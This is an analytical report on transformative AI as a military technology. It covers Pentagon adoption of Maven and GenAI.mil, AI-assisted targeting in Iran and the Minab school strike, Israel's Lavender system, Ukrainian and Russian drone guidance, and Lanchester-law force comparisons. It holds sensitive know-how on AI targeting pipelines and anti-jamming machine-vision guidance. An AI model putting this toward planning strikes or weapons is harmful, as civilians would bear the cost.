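# Transformative AI as a Military Technology: How It Could Reshape Military Power, and Who Should Be Able to See It

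## What does it mean to treat transformative AI as a military technology?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Treating it as a military technology means asking how it would affect states' ability to fight, deter and coerce one another. Many analysts expect it to have a greater effect than any single weapon, because the same AI could speed up intelligence work, planning, cyber operations, weapons research and production at once. This forecast is contested. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, describes it as a growing belief among some policymakers and analysts, and offers a preliminary assessment of it.

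The historical case for the forecast rests on inventions that were not weapons. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, point to the marine chronometer, a clock for merchant shipping that let captains work out their longitude and so brought distant coasts within reach of European navies. Steamships and quinine similarly extended the reach of European armies. The paper comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sells AI to the US military and has an interest in the comparison.

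Treating transformative AI as a military technology raises two questions. How far will it change military power? And who must be able to see that change happening, given that companies keep much of the work secret and militaries keep much of the rest secret?

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each chose their own, but most describe a system that does valuable tasks at least as well as a person, across a general range of work, with some autonomy. A stricter definition, AI that matches or exceeds human experts across nearly all cognitive work, is more useful for military questions. AGI is defined by what it can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects. A system well short of AGI might still remake an economy, and AGI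 might change rather little if institutions failed to adopt it.

Official US terminology now confuses this question. In September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in their correspondence, websites and job titles. Researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems beyond human-level general intelligence. Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new label marks no technical milestone.

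A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify keep changing. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT are the familiar product names. Training such a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A thief who copied the weights would get the product of the training without paying for it, which is why weights come up so often in discussions of military secrecy.

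Military effectiveness is how well armed forces turn money, people and equipment into fighting power, so two armies can buy the same model and get very different results. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the institution absorbs it. He compared the problem to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut.

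A decisive military advantage is a lead large enough to defeat or coerce any rival, including those with nuclear weapons, with acceptable losses. An army can become much more effective and still fall far short of this. In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) described two ways AGI might upset the balance of power. One is a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyber capability so good at finding flaws that a first strike leaves the enemy unable to strike back in kind. The other is a systemic shift, in which many militaries get the technology and those that adopt it best pull ahead. Mitre argues from the history of military innovation that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first.

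### Three roles for AI in military power

People arguing about military AI often mix up three different kinds of AI: narrow AI inside weapons, general models that staffs and analysts use, and AI that speeds up research and production.

Narrow AI does one job. Software that recognises vehicles in an image, for instance, can help steer a drone or missile onto its target in the last stretch of flight. Loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find something to hit, can carry such software. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, foresee versions that reorder their targets as battlefield conditions change. Software that did this well could still be useless for planning a convoy or summarising an intelligence report.

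Militaries use general AI models for desk work. According to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, defence officials have used the Pentagon's in-house AI platform to produce reports to Congress. Legislators learn what the military is doing partly from these reports, so even clerical uses can affect oversight. A person familiar with the work at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, that the great majority of military work is unclassified, much of it routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting.

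It is hard to say how much fighting power this produces. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, distinguishes gains in efficiency, which reduce the time or labour a routine task takes, from gains in effectiveness, which improve the quality of operations and decisions. A headquarters that writes its memos in half the time is more efficient, but it fights better only if the saved hours are put to military use or the memos lead to better decisions.

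The third role, faster research and production, could matter most, but it has the thinnest evidence. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made undersea sensing technology advance ten times faster. Ten years at that pace would yield a century of progress at the old one. By 2040, before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment, sensing would be fifty years ahead of what planners would otherwise expect when the submarines retire. These submarines carry nuclear missiles and deter attack because an enemy cannot find them. The tenfold figure is an assumption chosen to show what is at stake, and experiments at sea, manufacturing and procurement could all keep the real number lower. For production, Mitre asked senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could supply the equivalent of a million top programmers on demand.

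The roles overlap. The Pentagon's first large AI project used narrow image recognition to help human analysts, and general models are now part of the same family of software. The uses can also be divided differently. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, the journalist Shashank Joshi sorts them into insight, autonomy and decision support. Sorting by role helps keep evidence about one use from being mistaken for evidence about another. For example, neither a drone's hit rate nor the number of officers with chatbot accounts indicates whether AI will speed up submarine detection.

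### How frontier models entered the US military

Private companies develop frontier models for civilian markets, and armed forces buy access. Mishra and colleagues find private firms ahead of governments at every stage, from designing chips to training models. Google, Meta and OpenAI initially banned military use of their models but later dropped the bans. The US Army has since brought senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and the data-analysis company Palantir into a new unit, Detachment 201.

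The US military began with narrow AI. In April 2017 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, set up Project Maven. The project, with Google as its partner, used neural networks to identify and classify possible targets in more data than human analysts could handle. Palantir later took over, and its Maven Smart System is now the military's main AI-enabled software for intelligence and targeting. In December 2021 the department created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to unite its scattered data and AI efforts.

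The Pentagon was slower to adopt generative AI, which writes text or code on request. Its Task Force Lima studied the technology for almost 18 months before the department accepted it as a continuing investment, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Adoption then sped up. OpenAI won a first contract, and in July 2025 CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the maker of the Grok model, with a ceiling of $200 million each. The companies were to build "agentic" workflows, in which software carries out a chain of tasks with limited supervision. The ceilings limit spending rather than guarantee it, and they total $800 million, while the budget request for fiscal year 2027 included $58.5 billion for AI-related military investments. The 2025 contracts therefore mattered more for the relationships they opened than for the money.

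On 9 December 2025 the War Department (2025) launched GenAI.mil, a portal through which service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial models, starting with Gemini. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced in February that ChatGPT would be added next, but ChatGPT and Grok did not become available until 31 August. Both can handle sensitive but unclassified government information.

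The Pentagon's use of generative AI grew quickly. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026), a senior official said that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began, with models the military had largely built for itself. By September 2026, according to the official, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million were using generative AI nearly every day. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher official figure. The 1.7 million figure had already appeared in the department's August announcements, so it may have been out of date. Both figures come from officials promoting the platform, and neither measures what the users accomplished.

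The next step is to move the models out of public view. In May 2026, eight technology companies agreed to deploy their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Anthropic was not among them, after a dispute over limits on how the military could use Claude. Officials also plan to put frontier models on secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which restrict knowledge to a short list of cleared people. On 13 November, the CDAO, the office behind much of this, became the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, 2026, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*).

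China published its national AI development plan in July 2017, three months after Project Maven began. In 2020 its leadership affirmed "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and related technologies, as part of modernising the People's Liberation Army by 2035. Under a policy of "military-civil fusion", the state ties the civilian AI industry to the armed forces, and Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with state security organs on request. An American company can refuse a contract, as Anthropic's case shows, but a Chinese company has much less room to do so. The Chinese military also draws on models from commercial developers. For example, researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations automatically. Mishra and colleagues think the Chinese system could plausibly move frontier research into military use more efficiently, but the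 legal power to demand cooperation does not guarantee that the army will use the technology well.

### Insight, and who has it

Insight is reliable knowledge, held by people outside a project, of what its AI can do, how it is used, what has gone wrong and who makes the decisions. A press release claiming millions of users gives outsiders information but not insight, because they can't check it.

Public insight, the kind available to citizens, journalists and independent researchers, is limited even on basic facts such as who runs a programme. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's first contract, it did not explain which missions the work would serve. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that the 2025 projects needed an independent assessment of the companies' claims, as safety-critical military systems have long required. After the renaming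 in November 2026, the AI office's website listed only two leadership posts, and spokespeople would not confirm to Vincent who was running the Maven programme.

Governmental insight is what legislators, auditors, courts and officials outside the project can learn about it, in secret where necessary. It can exist without public insight, since a committee can be briefed in closed session on matters that cannot be published. A Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, illustrates what such insight might include. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to disclose who can access their model weights, report national security incidents such as theft of the weights within 72 hours, and report worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding it to be material. The Pentagon would receive these reports and learn about its suppliers,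 but legislators would need other ways to learn what the Pentagon does with the models. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed how the department measures AI's effect on productivity among the questions Congress might ask.

Insight between states is what one government can reliably know about a rival's military AI. Nobody can order states to disclose this, and each side has reasons to bluff. Sarah Kreps, writing in a collection with colleagues, sees the main danger in a long period when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that inspection is difficult because the civilian and military uses of AI are closely intertwined and often functionally identical. An inspector confirming that a data centre served only commercial customers would have to look closely enough to learn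 the company's secrets, and perhaps the army's.

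## What has AI already changed in war?

So far, AI has most clearly changed how headquarters choose targets and how drones reach them. The evidence on targeting comes mainly from the US air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and from Israel's war in Gaza. The evidence on drones comes from Ukraine. Most of the figures come from governments at war or companies that supply them, so the source of each one matters.

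### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System puts intelligence from many sources on one map and lets users choose, order and review strikes from the same screen. Outsiders know about it mostly from Palantir's documents, official demonstrations and the interviews in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, brings this material together.

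The process starts with data. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, which can include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written reports. Analysts used to consult these on disconnected systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said his people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it.

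Computer-vision models then search the images. If a satellite photographs a missile launcher at the edge of a wood, the software draws a yellow box around the launcher, labels it, and gives the detection a confidence score. The military needs the software because it collects far more imagery than people can look at. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images.

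A person then checks the label. Confirming that the object is a launcher does not make it a lawful target, so soldiers practise further steps, which *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study, lists. They locate the object, narrow the candidates to those they may lawfully attack, rank these by priority and assign them to units.

For a chosen target, the software proposes aircraft, artillery or missiles that could hit it, and ranks them by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The same map also shows the positions of friendly forces and civilians. An officer then approves the strike or passes the proposal up the chain of command. After the strike, drones or satellites photograph the site again, analysts record the damage, and the target is either removed from the list or put back on it.

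Only part of this is due to AI. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Putting the data in one place and sending approvals electronically would have saved much of that labour even if people had still found every target by eye.

### What language models add

Palantir brought Anthropic's model Claude into its classified software in late 2024. A language model lets an analyst question the system in ordinary English instead of building a search. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that such models also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and work out possible responses. They can search thousands of detections from the vision models for patterns over time. For example, a vision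 model might find a lorry in each of forty photographs, and a language model might then detect that the lorry visits the same warehouse every Thursday.

Some uses are clerical. Before the US can share intelligence with an ally, officials have to check it against disclosure rules, which is slow. Maven includes a language model that helps them search those rules.

Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets in Iran. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which relays reporting by the Washington Post and the Guardian, Maven with Claude integrated suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also recommended weapons, taking into account stockpiles and each weapon's past performance against similar targets, and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for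 a strike. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that the combined system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. According to New York Times reporting in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, however, Claude does not directly create targets.

These accounts may be compatible, since a language model can sort and rank records that analysts and vision models have already made. The ranking still matters, because officers short of time are likely to start at the top of the list. The Pentagon has since begun replacing Claude after its dispute with Anthropic, but the role of sorting and ranking records remains.

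### What the numbers measure

The most widely repeated figure about Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. The exercises start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

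Probasco relied on interviews with soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors, most of whom had a stake in the project, and on a visit to one exercise in June 2023. She left out operational details because the system was in use, so readers cannot tell how anyone measured "performance". The comparison is also between an exercise and a war. Satellites, networks and computers improved in the twenty years between the two cells, so AI cannot account for the whole difference. Still, the hundredfold cut in staff is so large that a stricter test would probably confirm much of it. In the Congressional Research Service's terms, this is a gain in efficiency.

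The speed figures have a weaker basis. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, targeting is now fifty times faster than before Maven. CSIS repeats these figures without giving a baseline or method for either.

US Central Command reported striking more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the campaign. The White House reported more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. CSIS describes the first day's total as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, judges that the US had not carried out precision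 strikes at this rate in its modern history, and that AI seemingly made the rate possible.

Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, roughly a third of the opening day's total. Even the opening day averaged only about 42 targets an hour. Army leaders involved in Scarlet Dragon had hoped for 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, treats a remark by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as apparent confirmation that the military has reached that goal. But Cooper said only that AI can do in seconds what used to take hours or days, which describes how long one process takes and doesn't establish how many decisions a headquarters can make well in an hour.

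If targeting really is fifty times faster and the first day ran at ten times the old rate, then something other than targeting limited the number of strikes. The limit may have been the supply of weapons, the number of launchers within range, or the difficulty of getting past the enemy's defences. Commanders can also spend months stockpiling weapons and listing targets for an opening day, which they cannot do for day thirty. The strikes on air defences made later flights safer regardless of which software had picked the targets. No similar campaign has been fought without Maven, so analysts cannot separate AI's contribution from these other factors.

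A count of targets struck measures the campaign's output, and an empty shed adds as much to it as a missile factory. The count does not show how much of Iran's capacity to fight survived, or whether the campaign achieved what the US wanted.

It also doesn't show how many of the targets were the right ones. The White House maintained that all of them were legitimate military targets, while the New York Times and other outlets documented destroyed civilian buildings. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based group, recorded more than 1,700 civilian deaths in the war. We don't know whether a slower campaign without AI would have killed more or fewer civilians.

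The only public measure of Maven's accuracy comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), the system correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 percent. At 60 percent, analysts would have about 400 mistakes to catch in every thousand labels. CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, which is plausible given how fast the underlying technology has moved, but it offers no newer accuracy figure.

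RUSI points out that no algorithm takes in raw data and turns out a finished, approved target. AI tools perform or assist with particular tasks, such as merging intelligence, spotting and tracking objects, drafting and comparing plans, matching weapons to targets, estimating collateral damage and assessing results. The amount of automation varies by task. RUSI is concerned that when people work with much faster machines, the machine's pace may come to drive the decision. It also thinks the focus on targeting has drawn attention away from less dramatic uses. The US Defense Logistics Agency alone cites more than 200 use cases for AI and 55 models at various stages of deployment.

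### The school strike in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard compound and had been part of it until 2016. Amnesty International found that guided weapons hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the compound.

Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media first reported 165 deaths and later 168, but news reports disagree about what the second figure covers. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by The Korea Times, gives 168 as the total, most of them children. A CNN report carried by Egypt Independent gives 168 as the number of children killed, along with 14 adults. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the toll at 175 or more. Amnesty counted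 156 dead, over 120 of them children, and a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. These last two counts are the best available because they come from investigators and nearly agree. They may not be fully independent, however, since the local prosecutor also gave 156, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

The missiles were almost certainly American. US military investigators reached that conclusion provisionally in March, and in May Cooper conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The Trump administration has not formally accepted responsibility.

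The UN mission concluded in September that the missiles were aimed at the school building, which would rule out a stray missile or spillover from the attack next door. As Reuters reported in Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission found that US forces had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and did not verify it well enough. It found no evidence of military use of the school. It held that there were reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because US forces knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and struck it recklessly. The US had not answered the mission's requests for information, so these findings rest on evidence from outside the US military. President Trump's statement in June that "nobody" had intentionally attacked a girls' school is consistent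 with the mission's account if the planners mistook the building for part of the base.

That mistake seems to have begun with an old record. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that US intelligence maps did not show the building's conversion to civilian use. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps such targeting data, and intelligence officers are supposed to check old entries against recent imagery, but Iran's naval sites had not been a priority for the agency.

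AI's part in this is less clear. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to human error in wartime. A later Bloomberg investigation, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), reported a larger role for AI. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that Maven took in the outdated record and included the site among its recommendations for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

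The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a different failure, reported by CNN. Three of CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets carried repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency".

RUSI attributes the strike to faulty historical data and calls it a human error, likely made worse by deep cuts to the offices that work to limit civilian harm. Its researchers think AI tools were almost certainly involved in tracking the target, modelling the strike or choosing the weapon, and that commanders, analysts and technicians must answer for the result. This seems right about where the error started, since a wrong database entry could have misled planners in 2003 too. But it doesn't explain why nobody caught the error. A staff that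 had to prepare each target by hand would have had more chances to notice that this one was a school, though it would also have been more tired and got through fewer targets. Better image recognition would not obviously have helped, because the weapons hit the building the planners had chosen, and the planners were mistaken about what it was used for.

Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity near targets. Pentagon officials say Maven neither selects nor removes targets by itself and cannot correct the official databases, so a person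 must fix any wrong entry.

On 23 October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision on Minab. He is probably right, and few people have claimed otherwise. The dispute is about how much checking went into that decision, and as of that date the Pentagon had not published the investigation that might settle it.

### Israel's targeting systems in Gaza

Testimony from Gaza describes what human review of AI-selected targets can involve. The Israeli military used a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, to pick out buildings and other structures to strike, and another called Lavender to pick out people. At one point Lavender's database held 37,000 potential targets, mostly suspected junior members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Analysts reviewed the output and sent their conclusions to a more senior intelligence officer for confirmation.

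Six Israeli intelligence officers described the work to the publications +972 and Local Call. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target and had added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". He used that time to check that the target was male, since the two groups do not recruit women. At that pace, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

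The officers spoke anonymously, and their account covers one period of the war. The Israeli military has disputed it, describing Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and saying that analysts examine each target independently. If the officers are right, a military can follow a rule that a human must approve every strike even when that human does almost no checking. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it. Bloomberg's sources described something similar at Central Command.

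### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI has mattered most when built into weapons, and Ukraine's main weapon is the drone. A US general called the war a "laboratory" for Maven, but the version Ukraine received did not provide sensitive intelligence, the most advanced functions, or precise targeting data.

Drones caused 96 percent of Russia's 35,551 battlefield casualties in March 2026, or about 34,000, according to Vision of Humanity. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, claimed that drones killed or seriously injured more than 240,000 Russian soldiers in 2025, an average of 20,000 a month. If the two figures count the same thing, the monthly toll had risen by about 70 percent. President Volodymyr Zelensky has set a target of 50,000 soldiers a month, the level at which the Ukrainian military believes Russia would lose its advantage in manpower. Ukraine has good reason to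 publicise high Russian losses, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, though the dominance of drones is harder to doubt.

The official figures do not show how much of the share attributed to drones is due to AI, because they do not separate drones that carry guidance software from those that don't. Ukraine built its fleet by fixing explosives to cheap commercial frames, and a person can fly such a drone with a video screen and a radio link, without any AI.

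AI's contribution is easiest to see when the enemy jams a drone's radio link. A jammer fills the radio band with noise, so the pilot loses the picture and the drone stops receiving commands. This tends to happen near the target, where the jammer is close and the pilot is far away. With machine-vision guidance, the pilot selects the target from a distance while the picture is still clear. A small computer on the drone then tracks the target in the video and steers the last few hundred metres by itself, so jamming the link at that stage achieves little. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so the computer is in control only briefly.

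A second use of AI is to navigate drones without satellite signals, which jammers also block. Ukraine's newer "Martian" drones compare camera images with features of the terrain, and need neither GPS nor an operator controlling them by radio. They reportedly fly at up to 300 kilometres an hour. It is unclear whether they also choose their own targets. Yuriy Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, has said that fully autonomous weapons do not yet exist, though Ukraine has "partially implemented" autonomy in some devices.

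Russia has this technology too. It has added an image-recognition module to its Lancet, a loitering munition that has made more than 4,000 strikes on Ukrainian equipment since July 2022. The module runs on a commercial Nvidia computer, and its chip is hard to keep from an enemy because anyone can buy it. The module can select targets from preset categories without sending anything back to an operator, and Lancets can pass one another the positions of armoured vehicles.

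Software that steers by camera can also be countered, because it depends on what the camera can see and both armies hide their equipment. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Radio control, jamming, machine vision and camouflage against it have all been used since the full-scale war began in February 2022. Each advance in guidance therefore lasted at most a few years, and probably much less, before the other side partly countered it.

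## How would more capable AI change the way wars are fought?

More capable AI would probably favour large numbers of cheap machines, better deception and commanders who delegate. In time it might also favour cyber defenders. Burdette and six co-authors reach these main judgements in a January 2026 RAND report by dividing warfare into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They advise the US military to use AI to exploit mass, deception, delegated command and cyber resilience.

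These are all forecasts. *The Next War Will Be Won*, ScienceBlog's news account of the RAND report, says the report starts by asking what happens when AI removes human brainpower as a bottleneck in war. That would require software far more capable than what helped choose targets in Iran. If thinking becomes abundant, other things, including money, information and time, will stay scarce, and RAND reaches most of its conclusions by asking which of these limits each military competition.

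### Quantity against quality

For decades the Pentagon has bought small numbers of excellent, expensive weapons. An F-35 fighter costs about $80 million. A RAND paper argues that AI weakens the case for buying this way, because much of a fighter's cost comes from having a pilot. A robotic aircraft needs no ejection seat, life support or cockpit, and it has no pilot who must keep flying in peacetime to maintain their skills. An air force could store it for years, like a missile, and test it occasionally. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone.

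Whether the cheaper aircraft would win depends on how numbers turn into fighting power. RAND uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives it in a few lines. Let S be the number of superior aircraft and C the number of cheap ones. Each cheap aircraft destroys enemies at a rate k, and each superior aircraft destroys them nine times as fast. Each side then loses aircraft at a rate set by the number of enemies shooting at it:

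dS/dt = −kC

dC/dt = −9kS

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and gives 9S dS = C dC. Integrating both sides shows that one quantity never changes during the battle:

9S² − C² = constant

A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers count twice because a larger force has more shooters and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

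RAND's example sets 300 superior aircraft against 950 cheap ones. The superior force has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheap force has 950², or 902,500, so the cheap force wins. It loses about 646 aircraft to destroy 300 and has about 304 left, which is the square root of the 92,500 difference in strength. The superior aircraft never achieve nine kills for each loss, because that ratio holds only when the two sides have equal numbers.

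The ninefold edge comes from 1945. Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, so by the square law three times as many Mustangs would cancel out its advantage. The RAND paper suggests that nine to one is about as good as any side can get against a sophisticated opponent. The example's outcome depends on this judgement, because with an edge of slightly more than ten to one, the 300 would win. Better software could also go into the expensive aircraft and widen their lead.

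The result reverses if the battle is a series of duels, in which each aircraft meets one opponent at a time and the surplus has to wait. The cheap side then loses nine aircraft for each one it destroys, however many it has, so the quantity that stays constant is now 9S − C. This is Lanchester's linear law. The superior force has a strength of 9 × 300, or 2,700, against 950. It destroys all 950 and has about 194 aircraft left. The cheap side would need more than 2,700 aircraft to win. As *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out, a modest increase in numbers can make up for poor fighting ability under the square law but not under the linear one.

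The square law fits battles in which everyone can see and shoot at everyone else. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) lists its assumptions: both forces are exposed, each unit can target the enemy directly, and nobody gets reinforcements. The linear law fits hand-to-hand fighting, where only a limited number of people can reach one opponent at once. It also fits indirect fire, according to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025). Artillery that shells an area without seeing its targets hits more of them when more are there, so a bigger force has more guns but also gives the enemy more targets, and it loses one of its two advantages. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes a mixed case, in which the attacker fires into an area while the defender takes aim.

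Air combat could fall under either law. The square law is a fair approximation if long-range missiles and shared sensor data let all 950 cheap aircraft fire at once, but not if the superior aircraft are too stealthy for the cheap ones to find and target. MacKay advises a side whose strength is in numbers to bring every unit into the fight as fast as possible. If the 950 arrive in two equal waves, then under the square law the superior force would beat each wave in turn and finish with about 200 aircraft.

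Price changes the comparison again. If a crewed fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic one, the 950 robotic aircraft cost about as much as 202 crewed ones, so the winning force in RAND's example is about a third cheaper than the losing one. For the price of 300 crewed fighters, an air force could buy 1,410 robotic ones. The table shows the survivors in each case, with the same ninefold edge.

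| Cheap aircraft facing 300 superior ones | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 950 together | Cheap side wins, 304 left | Superior side wins, 194 left |
| 950 in two equal waves | Superior side wins, 200 left | Superior side wins, 194 left |
| 1,410 (same budget at 4.7 to 1) | Cheap side wins, 1,085 left | Superior side wins, 143 left |
| 600 (same budget at 2 to 1) | Superior side wins, 224 left | Superior side wins, 233 left |

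The last row shows why the RAND paper warns the Pentagon against equipping each robot with the best of everything. Under the square law, an air force that doubles the price of an aircraft gets half as many and must make each one four times as effective to break even. On equal budgets at the 4.7 ratio, crewed fighters would need an edge of about 22 to 1 under the square law but only 4.7 to 1 under the linear law. The assumed ninefold edge is well above the linear-law requirement.

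The price ratio covers only the aircraft, but an air force also has to buy missiles, bases and transport for however many it fields. No one knows whether a Valkyrie-like drone would be only nine times worse than a J-20, because the figure of nine comes from a different pair of aircraft in a different century.

More detailed simulations also suggest that numbers may help less than the square law predicts. In *A Metamodel for Describing the Outcomes of the MANA Cellular Automaton*, units move around a simulated battlefield instead of all facing each other at once, and a numerical advantage does not improve the larger force's loss ratio in the way Lanchester's equations predict. Where the units stand and how they cluster affects who can shoot whom. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) models one drone swarm defending against another. When the defenders' weapons have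 too short a range, the attacking swarm is in effect 10 to 100 times larger. Range probably matters so much because the attackers steer away from defenders. This result applies to one simulated scenario, but cheap drones that can't get within range add nothing, however many there are.

Still, cheap weapons have beaten expensive ones that were within their reach. Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gave this example in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. AI would add coordination. Ukraine's drones mostly fly under remote control and do not cooperate, and Scharre thinks 10,000 drones attacking together from several directions at once would be very different from 10,000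 hunting separately. The square law implies the same, since it counts only units that fight at the same time.

### Hiding against finding

A force has to assemble before it can attack together, and the enemy may see it do so. Some analysts expect satellites, drones and software that combines their data to create a transparent battlefield, where nothing large can hide. Scharre has good evidence for part of this. American intelligence saw Russia preparing to invade Ukraine in 2022, and the United States shared the findings with European allies. At the front, soldiers report that they can't gather troops for an assault because drones spot them and the defenders get ready. If AI makes surprise attacks harder, Scharre told Rodriguez, it could reduce the incentive to start wars.

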